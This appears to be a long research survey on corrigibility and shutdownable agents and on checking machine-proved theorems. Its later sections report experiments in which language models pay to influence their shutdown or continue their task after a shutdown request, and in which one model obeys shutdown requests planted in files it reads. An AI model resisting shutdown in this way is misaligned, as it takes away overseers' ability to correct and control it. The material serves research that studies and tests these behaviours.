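Several readers were sceptical. In *new paper corrigibility with utility preservation*, the forum thread that announced the paper, one reader doubted that corrections of this kind would scale to what they ultimately wanted from corrigibility, but thought the approach could still be useful. A co-author of the 2015 paper, who had not yet read Holtman's, expected to be very surprised if it lived up to its abstract.

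Another researcher, after reading about six pages, objected to the wording of the abstract's promise of a safety layer for "arbitrarily advanced" agents, because the proofs concern formal properties that might match corrigible behaviour only in some situations. The researcher also asked how an agent could tell a person pressing the button from a rock falling on it, and thought "super-intelligent" was a misleading name for an optimal policy in a toy world.

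Holtman replied that "corrigible" in the paper is shorthand for the six desiderata, that the abstract mentions a restriction to "non-hostile universes", and that much of the paper explores such limits. Holtman added that nobody could guarantee perfect safety in all circumstances, but that engineers routinely make systems recognise a simple signal such as a stop button. Holtman advised against building any system that might redesign its whole way of reasoning. In later papers, Holtman largely avoided the word "corrigibility". Holtman told a reader that the follow-up paper explains the simulation better, as a game between two players.

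The critics were right that a reader could easily take the abstract as a promise about real systems. But their objections were mostly about what "corrigible" should mean. The most damaging counterexample to the list of desiderata came from Holtman's own second simulation, in which the agent satisfies the list and still lobbies.

Hudson (2025) raises a more technical objection in *Corrigibility Transformation*. An earlier design by other researchers works only if the model leaves out the agent itself and its shutdown signals, and Hudson writes that Holtman's design has a similar problem. This fairly describes the assumption that the world must not react to the agent's reward function. It fits the improved agent less well, because the proof for that agent does not need the assumption.

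Hudson's own design also places the goal inside the state of the world. The agent can freely refuse any update, so it has no reason to work to prevent one. Its reward for each action is the expected value under the original goal if the agent were to refuse updates, plus a small bonus for accepting them. The agent considers only this immediate reward. In Hudson's example, an agent can walk directly to a target across a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, or make a detour to disable such requests. Taking the direct route and refusing updates has the highest value under the original goal. The bonus makes taking the direct route and accepting updates score slightly higher still, so the agent does that.

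Hudson proves that this works for nearly any goal, and tests it in small grid worlds and on language models through prompts. As in Holtman's design, the agent has to give something up to prevent updates.

Holtman asked for a "clean room" re-implementation, in which somebody else would rebuild the simulator and its scenarios from the paper alone. Nobody seems to have published one, or a machine-checked version of the proofs. The closest machine-checked work may be *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), which models human oversight of AI and proves 17 theorems in Lean with no steps left open. The theorems cover only the part of the argument that concerns order relations, and the inequalities that need real analysis remain unchecked. Holtman's proofs should be easier to formalise if the model runs for a finite number of time steps, because they would then need only finite sums, maxima and the substitution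 of equal terms.

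## Checking the formal statement when software writes the proof

Holtman wrote the car-factory proofs by hand, and until recently, turning them into machine-checked proofs would have taken a lot of work. A table in *Theory-Level Autoformalization* gives five years for the formal proof of the four-colour theorem and eleven for that of the Kepler conjecture. AI systems now write long formal proofs much faster. *AI4SLT* (Zhang, Lee and Liu, 2026) describes about 30,000 lines of Lean that an AI coding agent wrote in about 500 hours of supervised work. *The End of Consensus Research?* (Burgelin, Guerraoui and colleagues, October 2026) reports that AI agents designed a new protocol for keeping copies of a database in agreement, programmed it and proved it safe in Lean. This took about 24 hours and an estimated $199 of computing.

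People are unlikely to read software-written proofs line by line, and a proof checker makes this unnecessary. Miranda (2026) argues in *Asking the Right Question* that people should check the formal statement and let software check the proof. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem has a very long proof but a short statement, so a person only has to confirm that the Lean version of the statement matches the informal one.

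The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is unusually easy to check because it mentions only whole numbers, addition and powers. A theorem about an agent depends on definitions of the agent, its options and its shutdown, and an error in any of them changes the theorem. Even standard definitions can be wrong. Burgelin and colleagues required their protocols to be linearizable, which means that clients see answers consistent with one sequence of commands, in an order that respects real time. They had to use a corrected version of the definition that other researchers had published. Their proofs also cover only safety, so a protocol that never answered any client would pass. They conclude that human experts must still certify what the agents produce.

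### False statements and easy ones

The library that Zhang and colleagues built covers the mathematics behind estimates of how well a trained model will do on new data. People planned the proofs and the AI agent filled in the details. Three of the statements they gave it were false, and all three survived several rounds in which the AI reviewed its own work:

- One needed a limit on how quickly a covering number grows. The covering number of a set is the number of balls of a given radius needed to cover it. The assumptions guaranteed only that this number was finite.
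- One said that at least one of two conditions always holds, but for some parameter values neither does.
- One used the area of a rectangle as an upper limit on the area under a curve. This works if the curve only falls, but not if it rises and falls.

People found all three errors by constructing counterexamples. A simple counterexample to the first is a set of a thousand points, each 1.5 units from every other. One ball of radius 2 covers them all, but a ball of radius 1 covers only one point, so halving the radius multiplies the covering number by a thousand. Adding more points makes this factor arbitrarily large.

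Lean will not accept a complete proof of a false statement unless the assumptions or axioms contradict each other or Lean itself has a bug, so a false statement mostly wastes time. Zhang and colleagues describe a successful proof of a false statement as the most dangerous failure they met, but in these three cases the agent kept reporting `sorry`, the word that marks a gap in a Lean proof, and proposed ever larger rewrites. They sensibly recommend rechecking the statement when this happens. A statement that is too easy is more dangerous because an agent will not get stuck on it.

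AI translation produces many formal statements that are trivial to prove. In *FVSpec*, Dougherty, von Hippel and colleagues (2026) had AI agents turn tests of real Python programs into Lean theorems. When an agent could not work out a function's return type, it sometimes chose a type with only one possible value. The theorem that a sorting function returns this value is then true of any function with that return type, whether or not it sorts. Dougherty and colleagues remove such theorems with a text search, but acknowledge that the remaining ones may still differ in meaning from the original tests. They also score how closely each translation follows the structure of its source, but warn that a high score does not guarantee the same meaning. In 41% of their samples, the Lean version of the program is only a placeholder.

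The system that writes the proof may also change what is being proved, for example by adding an axiom. Dougherty and colleagues record any extra axioms so that people can look for such changes. On Lean's public leaderboard for AI provers, people review each new problem before accepting it, and a tool called comparator automatically checks the submitted solutions. Comparator stops a solver from replacing the problem with an easier one, but it can't check whether the reviewers accepted the right problem.

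### The proof about natural latents

Agent foundations is the theoretical study of what agents, goals and concepts are. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), who work in this field, ask what properties an AI's internal concepts would need for people to translate them reliably into human ones. In their model, two agents make the same predictions about what they can observe, but explain it with different hidden variables, called latents. A latent is *natural* if it meets two conditions, at least approximately:

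- Mediation: for anyone who knows the latent, one observation reveals nothing more about the other.
- Redundancy: each observation alone reveals everything about the latent that the two reveal together.

A reader of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, a 2025 post by Wentworth and Lorell, offered an example in which the temperature affects whether your mirror is foggy and whether you have goosebumps. If both change at about the same temperature, you can learn as much about the temperature from the mirror as from your skin. But you still don't know the exact temperature, so the temperature is only a *stochastic* natural latent. A *deterministic* one is a variable whose value you can work out from either observation alone, such as whether it is cold enough for the mirror to fog.

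The post claimed to prove that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists that is nearly as good. Wentworth and Lorell then rewrote an earlier paper around deterministic latents, and mentioned the new result when they introduced it in *Natural Latents*. But Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found that one step of the proof was wrong because it dropped a term that was supposed to become negligible and didn't. They had a numerical counterexample to that step, but one of them spent a full day looking for a bug in the code before doubting the proof. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar numbers and dismissed them as rounding errors. A calculation in exact arithmetic confirmed the counterexample. The conjecture still looked true, because in every case Gillen and Harwood tried, the best deterministic latent had at most about twice the error of the best stochastic one.

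On 11 August 2026, Lorell announced a Lean proof, the result of about a month's work with language models. Write *X* and *Y* for the two observations. The theorem says that for some constant *C*, and for any *X* and *Y* with finitely many values, there is a deterministic latent Γ such that every other latent Λ satisfies

*I*(*X*; *Y* | Γ) + *H*(Γ | *X*) + *H*(Γ | *Y*) ≤ *C* × [*I*(*X*; *Y* | Λ) + *I*(Λ; *X* | *Y*) + *I*(Λ; *Y* | *X*)]

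Here *H*(Γ | *X*) measures how uncertain Γ remains once *X* is known, and *I*(*X*; *Y* | Λ) measures how much information *X* and *Y* still share once Λ is known. The left side is the total error of the deterministic latent, and the bracket is the total error of the stochastic one. The withdrawn proof had *C* = 9. Lorell's proof gave *C* = 1771, which others have since reduced to 96, and a separate Lean proof shows that *C* cannot be below 1.948.

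Lorell did not write out the proof in ordinary mathematics because it was too ugly, so readers had to judge it mostly by its statement. One reader thought it plausible that the AI had proved something other than what Lorell intended, having seen this happen even with simple proofs. Another asked two AI models to check the statement, and both approved it. This is weak evidence, because the false statements in Zhang and colleagues' library had also passed AI review.

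Much better evidence came from a researcher who had already formalised the same conjecture, without AI and before the announcement. This researcher wrote a short Lean proof that derives the independent version from Lorell's theorem, and checked the result with comparator. This proved a statement written by a person, so nobody had to trust Lorell's wording or any other text written by an AI. The statement could still be wrong if its author had misunderstood the conjecture, but the check would almost certainly have exposed an AI that had quietly made the problem easier.

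The same discussion contains a case where the formal statement was wrong. With help from GPT-5.6, another reader extended the theorem from two observations to any number and announced a Lean proof. The reader had looked over the definitions and been happy with them, but reported in the same message having just noticed a mistake. The proof covered latents that can be recovered from all the observations except any one, but the reader had meant latents that can be recovered from any single observation. The two conditions are the same for two observations and differ only when there are three or more, so testing the new definition on the original problem would not have revealed the mistake. The reader soon published proofs of both versions.

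A small change to the statement can also make it false. One reader wanted a stronger theorem, in which the deterministic latent must do at least as well as the original latent on mediation alone, and its redundancy error must be at most a constant multiple of the original's. An AI model found a counterexample. Suppose that *X* is a fair coin and *Y* is a copy of it that is wrong 10% of the time. Let Λ reveal *X* 1% of the time and nothing otherwise. Its redundancy error is about 0.005 bits. A constant latent does slightly worse than Λ on mediation, so it doesn't meet the stronger theorem's requirements. Every other deterministic latent has a redundancy error of at least 0.47 bits, a hundred times as much as Λ. Making Λ reveal *X* less often makes this ratio arbitrarily large. The counterexample doesn't refute Lorell's version, which adds the errors together, because the constant latent has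 almost the same total error as Λ.

### The expected-utility theorem in Lean

Most theorems about agents assume that an agent maximises expected utility. The usual justification is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. If an agent's preferences between lotteries, which assign a probability to each possible outcome, satisfy a few axioms, then the agent chooses as though it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. In *From Axioms to Algorithms*, Li (2025) presents a Lean proof of this theorem and offers it as a foundation for AI alignment.

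The continuity axiom usually states that if an agent strictly prefers *p* to *q* and *q* to *r*, then some mixture of *p* and *r* is better than *q*, and another is worse. Li requires a strict preference only between *p* and *r*, so *q* may be exactly as good as *p*, or even *p* itself. If *q* is *p*, the axiom implies that some mixture of *p* and *r* is better than *p*. But Li also proves, from the other axioms, that *p* is better than every such mixture. An agent that strictly prefers anything to anything else therefore violates the axioms. The theorem applies only to agents that are indifferent between all options, and the utility function they maximise has the same value everywhere.

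Li's worked example does not reveal this because its middle lottery is strictly between the other two. Li also writes that preferences based on utilities satisfy all the axioms, but the code checks only independence, the axiom that mixing a third lottery into both options doesn't change which one is better. A short program can test continuity for an agent that wants a prize. It describes each lottery by the chance of winning:

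```python
from fractions import Fraction as F
from itertools import product

chances = [F(i, 4) for i in range(5)]
weights = [F(i, 100) for i in range(1, 100)]

def continuity_holds(p, q, r):
    mixtures = [a * p + (1 - a) * r for a in weights]
    return max(mixtures) > q > min(mixtures)

cases = [(p, q, r) for p, q, r in product(chances, repeat=3)
         if p >= q >= r and p > r]
failures = [c for c in cases if not continuity_holds(*c)]
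print(len(cases), len(failures))
```

The program prints 30 and 20. In all 20 failures, *q* equals *p* or *r*. The program tries only 99 mixtures, so it could in principle miss the right one, but no mixture of a good lottery and a worse one can be better than the good one.

Several of Li's results still hold. The check of independence is correct for every utility function. The results that use only the ordering and independence axioms would also hold for agents with real preferences. The main theorem should be easy to repair by requiring *q* to be strictly between *p* and *r* and treating ties separately.

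The alignment definitions have more serious problems. Li defines an "aligned" AI as one that satisfies the axioms and two further conditions. The safety condition is supposed to make the AI avoid catastrophes. It requires that for every lottery with some chance of a catastrophe, there is a lottery that the AI considers at least as good. Every lottery is at least as good as itself, so every AI satisfies this condition.

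The second condition is supposed to make the AI defer to clear human preferences. In Li's explanation, the AI prefers *p* to *q* if humans prefer *p* to everything that they prefer *q* to. The code swaps *p* and *q* in the "if" part. If people prefer a cure to a plague, they also prefer the cure to everything they consider worse than the plague, so the code requires the AI to rank the plague at least as high as the cure.

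The faulty continuity axiom hides this reversal, because an AI indifferent to everything also ranks the two equally. If somebody fixed only that axiom, an AI with exactly the opposite of human preferences would count as aligned, and an AI that shared them would not.

The safety condition would still be too weak if it required a strictly better alternative to every risky lottery. An AI that values a utopia at 1, a catastrophe at 0.9 and an ordinary day at 0 would meet this requirement, because the utopia is better than any lottery that risks a catastrophe. But the AI would still choose a certain catastrophe over an ordinary day.

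Li's code for learning rewards from human choices declares as an axiom that a learned model's preferences are complete and transitive if the model fits a non-empty set of choices that don't directly contradict each other. The axiom is false because the formula linking the model's preferences to its utilities is only a default that users can replace. For example, a model whose only preference is for A over B fits a dataset containing only that choice, but it doesn't rank A as at least as good as A, as completeness requires. Anyone who uses the axiom can therefore prove any statement, but the utility theorem doesn't depend on it.

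A final listing is meant to compute utilities from preferences, and a comment in it gives utilities of 0.85 for Apple shares and 0.72 for Microsoft shares. However, the function meant to compute them is a placeholder that returns 0 for every input. Li labels it as a placeholder, but also describes the code as providing machine-checked guarantees for aligned AI, which these definitions do not support.

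### Five checks and their limits

None of these errors needed a long search. Before accepting a machine-checked theorem about an agent, or better still before asking an AI to prove it, a reader can check the statement in five ways:

1. Evaluate the definitions on examples with known answers.
2. Run a counterexample finder.
3. Prove some simple consequences that ought to follow.
4. Try to prove the negation.
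5. Compare the statement with an independent formalisation.

The examples should include one that ought to pass, one that ought to fail and some extreme cases. For the utility axioms, it is enough to test an agent that prefers a car to nothing, as long as the test lets two of the three lotteries be equal. Extreme cases also reveal conventions that a reader might not expect. Zhang and colleagues define the "metric entropy" of a set as the logarithm of its covering number, but their code returns 0 if no finite number of balls can cover the set. Such a set therefore gets the same value as a single point. This doesn't affect their main theorem, which excludes such sets, but somebody who reused the definition elsewhere could get a false bound. Examples cover only the cases that somebody thought to try. If the reader has to write a second version of the definitions that Lean can run, that version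 may also not match the original.

Counterexample finders choose the examples automatically. Plausible, a tool for Lean, substitutes randomly generated values into a statement and reports any that make it false. Isabelle has the model finder Nitpick and also Quickcheck, which works like Plausible but can try all small values in order. These tools are good at finding false statements, but they can't detect a statement that is true but too weak, because it has no counterexample. They can also miss a false statement if the values they try rarely satisfy its assumptions. For example, four random numbers almost never add to 1, so a tool that picks four probabilities independently will discard nearly every case. The modeller can avoid this by generating four positive numbers and dividing each by their total.

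The best way to catch a formal statement that is too weak is to prove simple consequences of it. A definition of alignment should let us prove that an aligned AI never ranks a catastrophe above everything else, and that an AI with exactly human preferences is aligned. If people have any strict preferences, the second proof fails for Li's definition, because an AI that shared them would violate the continuity axiom. The first proof succeeds, but only because every AI that satisfies the axioms is indifferent to everything. Assumptions that are too strict make such consequences easy to prove, so the reader also needs a nontrivial example that satisfies the assumptions. A search for any agent that satisfies Li's axioms would just return the indifferent one.

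Trying to disprove a statement now takes little human effort, because the AI can work on the proof and the disproof at the same time. Dougherty and colleagues accept either as a solution. It is also worth asking the AI to prove that each condition in a definition holds for every agent. For Li's safety condition, that proof takes one line. If the AI finds neither a proof nor a disproof, the reader has learned little, since Wentworth and Lorell's conjecture went a year without either. Searching for a disproof also can't catch a true statement that isn't the intended one, because no disproof exists.

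An independent formalisation is the strongest of the five checks, but also the most work. Two people write the statement separately, ideally before either has seen a proof, and then try to prove in the proof assistant that the two versions are equivalent. Unlike differential testing, which compares the outputs of two programs on the same inputs, an equivalence proof covers every case. A proof that one version implies the other, like the proof from Lorell's version to the independent one, is enough if people trust the implied version. The check fails if both people make the same mistake, which is more likely if they copy the same published axiom, and probably also if they use the same AI model.

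When the equivalence proof fails, the point where it gets stuck can show how the two formal statements differ. Suppose one person formalises "the agent does not prevent a press" as a rule about incentives and another formalises it as a rule about behaviour. The proof will get stuck on a robot that would gain from jamming the button but cannot reach it, because that robot breaks only the rule about incentives. Software can find this case, but people have to decide whether the robot should count as corrigible.

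## Keeping the model and the built system in agreement

An equivalence proof can show that two formal statements agree, but someone still has to check that the built system behaves as they describe. The system can differ from its proved model at the start because a programmer misread the design. It can also diverge later, when the code changes without a matching update to the model or when the environment stops behaving as the model assumes.

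This drift can easily happen with the warehouse robot. Suppose the designer values shutdown at 9, inside the proved range of 7.5 to 10.2. Working is then worth 9.6 and jamming the button is worth 9. Later the warehouse fits a faster arm, so jamming reduces the job's value by 0.1 units instead of 1. Jamming is now worth 9.9, and the robot jams its button. A proof assistant would still accept the proof, because nobody has changed the model.

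### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for errors in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. Each keeps copies of data on several servers. The researchers read the code and specifications, guessed where a function might be missing or wrong, and tested each guess. They also wrote a fuzzer, a program that disturbed a system's surroundings by duplicating and reordering network packets and leaving disk writes half finished. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the others.

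They found 16 bugs:

| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | The proof still passes if a server carries out a repeated request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | The build tool reports success when the prover crashes |
| Code linking the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashes when a request arrives in two pieces |
| The protocols themselves | 0 | |

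The researchers found no protocol bugs in the verified systems, even though they spent more than eight months searching and looked specifically for them. Users of four unverified systems reported 12 protocol bugs in a single year. The comparison is rough because the unverified systems have many more features and users, but it suggests that the proofs prevented the errors they covered.

Most of the 11 bugs in the linking code came from false assumptions about the outside world. Chapar's algorithm, for example, assumes a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates through a method that can lose or duplicate packets. A duplicated packet could overwrite newer data with older data, so a user could see a reply without the original message. The developers correctly answered that the guarantee holds if the network behaves as the proof assumes, but it does not protect users when the network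 behaves differently. One crash in Verdi even came from code that a tool had generated from the verified program. A function in that code ran out of memory when a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, and the proof did not cover memory use.

Mutants and vacuity checks can catch specification bugs like the two in IronFleet and Chapar. IronFleet's code ignores repeated requests, but its specification doesn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to remove this protection, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had not understood the property to include this protection. In Chapar, a test program checked a condition immediately after confirming that the same condition was true, so the check could never fail.

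Fonseca and colleagues wrote a program to find such gaps automatically by disabling random pieces of code and rerunning the verifier. To find a change that removed the protection and still passed verification, the program needed an average of 18 attempts in one IronFleet function and 8,015 in another.

The tool bugs were the most alarming, because two of them compounded each other. IronFleet came with a copy of the prover that crashed on startup because of incompatible library files. The build tool then missed the crash message and reported that the program had passed, even if the program asserted something false. An easy precaution is to check occasionally that the verifier rejects a false statement.

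Fonseca and colleagues turned their methods into a testing toolkit that detects 13 of the 16 bugs. They already knew about these bugs when they designed it, so the figure doesn't predict how many new ones it would find. Testing this way is still efficient, because the toolkit skips the verified code and concentrates on the few hundred lines that connect it to everything else.

### Running a simple version beside the real one

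ShardStore is the program that stores customers' data on the disks of S3, Amazon's file-storage service. In 2021 it had about 45,000 lines of code and a new release every week, so a conventional proof would have been hard to keep up to date. In *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node*, Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues describe a method that takes less work. The team wrote reference models, which are much simpler programs that should return the same results as the real components. For example, one component keeps track of data through an elaborate structure spread over memory and disk, and its reference model is a plain table of keys and values.

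A test program generates a random sequence of operations, such as storing the value 5 under the key *a*, running the clean-up process, and deleting *a*. It runs the sequence on both the reference model and the real program, which must contain the same keys and values throughout. Clean-up does nothing in the reference model, so the test fails if clean-up changes a stored value in the real program. To simulate a crash, the test discards whatever the real program held only in memory, restarts the program, and compares it with a weaker reference model. For operations that overlap in time, the model checker Shuttle tries different orders.

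Random tests can also pass without exercising the behavior they are meant to check. ShardStore's keys are 64-bit numbers, so a key chosen at random for a read would almost never match one that the test had stored. The team therefore makes the generator reuse keys, and monitors which parts of the code the tests reach.

Amazon Science's *AWS team wins best-paper award for work on automated reasoning*, written by a member of the team, reports that the method found 16 bugs that the team would otherwise have found only through laborious testing, if at all. The reference models are about 1% as long as the components they describe. Together, the specifications added about 14% to the code, while conventional verification typically makes a code base two to ten times larger. Before each release, the team checks the program in hundreds of millions of scenarios.

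This method handles drift well. The models are written in the same language as the product and engineers review both together, so a change to one that contradicts the other soon makes a test fail. Bornholt and colleagues report that a third of the engineers had written their own models or checks. They also acknowledge that random testing gives a weaker guarantee than a proof, since it can miss a rare sequence of operations.

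Amazon combined proof and testing for Cedar, a language for rules about who may do what in a piece of software. Brooker and Desai explain that the team wrote one implementation in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and proved that it has several security properties. Those proofs don't cover the production version, which is written in Rust, so the team uses differential testing to compare the two implementations.

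Disselkoen and other Cedar developers reported in 2024 that they found four bugs while writing proofs and 21 more through differential testing and tests of individual properties. Comparing these counts understates the value of proof, because a finished proof rules out every further violation of the property in the verified version, including those that no test would have reached. Still, the bugs show how much can go wrong in a product whose core design has a proof.

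### Checking recorded runs

Engineers can compare the logs of a running service with its specification. Amazon's 2023 tool PObserve takes the logs of a distributed system and checks whether a specification in P allows the recorded behaviour. Brooker and Desai say that it works both during testing and in production. Engineers who wrote a specification to check a design can therefore keep using it to check the system for as long as it runs.

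Microsoft engineers wrote a TLA+ specification of the Confidential Consortium Framework, software for services that run on several servers. The framework was already in production and had conventional tests, and fully verifying it would have taken too much time and expertise. The engineers connected the specification to the code by trace validation, in which a model checker looks for a run of the specification that matches a recorded run of the program. *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (2024) documents six bugs that this work prevented.

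If no run of the specification matches the log, either the program did something forbidden or the specification is missing something that the program may legitimately do. Engineers have to examine the case to find out which. A match is weaker evidence, because it covers only what happened in the logged run. For example, a robot's log with no shutdown request is compatible with every rule about obeying one. The log must also contain the relevant information. If it omits the state of the button's wire, it may be impossible to tell whether the robot ignored a request or never received it.

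### Agents with a known best policy

A hand-written planner is ordinary software, so the ShardStore method works on it almost unchanged. A test program generates small random environments, an exact solver finds the optimal actions in each, and the test fails if the planner chooses any other action. When the design makes several actions equally good, the solver has to return all of them, or the test will fail when the planner's code correctly chooses one that the solver left out.

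Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, adds another source of disagreement. Training may not produce the optimal policy, even if the theorem describes that policy correctly. In a small enough environment, researchers can measure the difference between the trained policy and the optimal one.

Experiments on a proposal by Thornley provide a test. The proposal requires, among other things, that the agent not interfere with the shutdown button. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) suggests training agents to satisfy a condition called POST, which means having preferences only between runs of the same length, where a run ends when the agent shuts down. Thornley proves that POST and some further conditions imply that the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of different run lengths. Such an agent would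 never give anything up to change when it shuts down.

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, using simple agents that collect coins on a small grid. In their main example, a run lasts four steps, but stepping on a certain square adds four more. The best coin within reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. Preference is defined only by behaviour, so an agent prefers one run to another if it always chooses the first, and has no preference if it chooses between them at random. An agent that satisfies POST therefore picks a run length at random, then reliably takes the best coin available for that length.

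The agent plays a series of runs on the same grid without being able to tell which run it is in. In run number *i*, a coin worth *c* earns it

λ<sup>*N* − (*i* − 1)/*k*</sup> × *c*/*m*

where *N* is how often it has already chosen the current length, *k* is the number of possible lengths, *m* is the most it could collect in a run of that length, and λ is 0.9. Suppose that it has chosen the long run six times out of eight. The multiplier is then 0.9<sup>2</sup> = 0.81 for another long run and 0.9<sup>−2</sup> ≈ 1.23 for a short one. Dividing by *m* makes the two best coins equally valuable.

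Thornley and colleagues prove that every optimal policy for this reward maximizes two measures, neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is the entropy of the choice of length, which is 1 for an even choice between two lengths and 0 for a fixed choice. Usefulness is the average share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose.

They trained ten agents with this reward and ten with an ordinary one, for 131,072 runs each. By the theorem, an optimal agent would score 1 on both measures. The agents trained with this reward averaged 0.99 for Neutrality and 0.90 for Usefulness, so they learned to vary the length almost perfectly but still missed some coins. The ordinary agents scored 0.20 for Neutrality and 0.94 for Usefulness.

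The researchers also tested one of the proof's assumptions. Because *m* may be unknown in a complicated task, they removed the division by *m* and varied the value of one coin. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as neither coin was worth more than ten times the other. A threshold of 0.5 is loose, since an agent that chooses one length 89% of the time scores 0.5.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, moved on to neural networks and tested them on grids not used in training. With two common training algorithms, Neutrality rose from 0 under an ordinary reward to 0.75 and 0.77. Usefulness was 0.74 with both algorithms, compared with 0.67 and 0.64 under the ordinary reward. Cullen and colleagues had not expected this improvement, and suspect that varied behaviour keeps the agents from memorising the training grids.

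Thorstad objects that an agent can lose performance without lowering its Usefulness score. Suppose the best coin is worth 2 in a short run and 4 in a long one. An agent that always extends the run collects 4, and one that chooses evenly collects 3 on average, yet both have a Usefulness of 1. The loss has no upper limit if the coin in the long run can be arbitrarily valuable, although an agent that chooses evenly between two lengths always earns, on average, at least half of what the better length offers. Cullen and colleagues agree that the average score is closer to the ordinary meaning of usefulness, but they don't use it because an agent would have to prefer long runs to get the highest average. Their measure shows whether an agent fits half of the definition of POST, but not how much work a user would get from the agent.

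### Language models and the October correction

A planner's objective is written in its code, and a computer can calculate the optimal policy for a gridworld. A language model, however, has no written utility function. Its developers know which rewards they used in training, but the trained model may not maximise them. A theorem about utility maximisers therefore applies only if the model behaves like one.

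Cullen and colleagues trained language models on 2,048 written choices. In one choice, shutdown after 50,000 steps allows an analysis that scores 5 or 3, and shutdown after 100,000 steps allows an analysis that scores 9 or 7. A model that satisfies POST should sometimes choose the analysis that scores 5 and sometimes the one that scores 9, but never those that score 3 or 7.

A second test adds chance, which the training prompts lack. In one example, the model has a 0.65 chance of early shutdown, which scores 3, and a 0.35 chance of late shutdown, which scores 9. The model can write a script that changes these probabilities to 0.25 and 0.75, but writing it takes 2 points off both scores. The script raises the average score from 5.1 to 5.5, so a model that maximises its average score will write it. An agent of the kind Thornley's theorem describes will always refuse, because writing the script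 would lower its score by 2 points at either shutdown time.

The first version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, from April 2026, reported nearly perfect Neutrality scores of 0.998 and 0.999 for two small models. The average probability of influencing shutdown fell from 0.62 to 0.30 in one and from 0.42 to 0.23 in the other. The order of the options had partly driven some of these results. A model that always picks the first option may seem to choose between lengths at random. In October the researchers published new experiments with larger models, shuffled options, and brief reasoning before each answer. They also compared answers to the same prompt with the options in the same order, and almost all of the variation in the answers remained.

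The October version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* compares the POST reward with an ordinary reward for the task score. In the follow-up "low gain" test, influencing shutdown raises the average score by only 0.25 to 0.6 points.

| Model | Neutrality, POST reward | Influences shutdown: ordinary → POST reward | Same, low gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 | 87% → 68% | 71% → 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.76 | 98% → 93% | 91% → 73% |
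| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.65 | 86% → 66% | 76% → 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.88 | 94% → 75% | 93% → 71% |

All four models moved in the predicted direction. Random noise alone doesn't explain this, because noise moves a rate towards 50% and two of the rates ended below that. The models still influenced shutdown at least 95% of the time in control questions where doing so improved the score at one or both shutdown times and lowered it at neither.

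The theorem's conclusion is still false of all four models, because it implies that they would never pay to influence shutdown. Cullen and colleagues estimated Neutrality from eight answers per prompt, so few that a model that chose perfectly evenly would score only about 0.90. gpt-oss-20b scored close to that, at 0.88, and scored 0.99 on Usefulness, but it paid to influence shutdown in 75% of its answers.

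One explanation is that the model violates another of the theorem's conditions. Thornley and colleagues assume, for example, that an agent with no preference between two prospects will not give anything up to shift probability from one to the other. They compare an agent that does so to someone who freely decides to toss a coin and then pays to bias it, and they expect training to remove such behaviour from advanced agents. Another explanation is that the model learned to vary its answers only when a question resembles the training prompts. The recorded choices don't settle which explanation is right, but researchers could look for the same random choice of length in tasks that don't resemble those prompts.

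### What a clean record leaves open

In these tests, the models only state a choice, and nothing shuts down. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to checking logs. It takes recordings of AI agents working on programming tasks, inserts a shutdown request partway through, and tests what a model does next. The model can stop, postpone, refuse, or ask for a check of the request's digital signature. Across seven models and 63,000 tests, between 0.8% and 3.6% of responses failed to comply, depending on the source of the tasks. The highest rate for a single model on one set of tasks was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B.

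Each of these failures refutes the claim that the model always shuts down on request. Some models carried on even after the check had confirmed the signature. In most failures on the two sets of benchmark tasks, the model issued the next command for its task rather than openly refusing, so a log checker that looked only for refusals would have missed them.

A record without failures is much weaker evidence. On a third set, taken from real developers' sessions, four of the models complied in all 3,000 of their tests. If the tests were independent, a failure rate above 0.1% would be unlikely. But they came from only 50 sessions and cover only this kind of request. On one benchmark, Anthropic's Fable 5 had a failure rate of 0% when it could check signatures, and 23% when the request arrived as plain text with no way to check it.

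Even an unlimited record of perfect behaviour would not reveal an agent's utilities. In the three-action button example, an agent always works if its payment for a press is between 8 and 10, so payments of 8.5 and 9.9 produce the same behaviour as long as disabling the button lowers the score by 1. If an update reduces that penalty to 0.3, disabling is worth 9.7. Working is worth 9.25 to the agent with the 8.5 payment and 9.95 to the other, so the first disables its button and the second keeps working. An engineer could read the payment in a planner's code, but with a language model the engineer has to vary the penalty and observe the behaviour, which tests only the changes somebody thinks to try.

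Biyani and colleagues also hid shutdown requests in files that the models read during a task, where a model ought to ignore them. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which usually obeyed genuine requests, stopped for 26 of the 32 hidden ones. Qwen 3.8 27B, which had resisted most often overall, stopped for none. The rule "shuts down when asked" doesn't distinguish hidden requests from genuine ones, so under it Gemini's behaviour would be correct and Qwen's would be a failure. A specification for agents that read other people's files therefore has to define whose requests count, and the log has to record who sent each request.

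## What a running model cannot show, and what it costs

A record of obeyed shutdown requests covers only the requests in it, and a search of a small model has the same limit. *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) uses logic to explain why. The claim that a program is safe covers every input and every length of run, so no list of passed tests can prove it. Logicians call this a Π1 claim. One example is enough to prove a program unsafe, because that is a Σ1 claim, which requires only that a bad run exists.

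### Small cases and all cases

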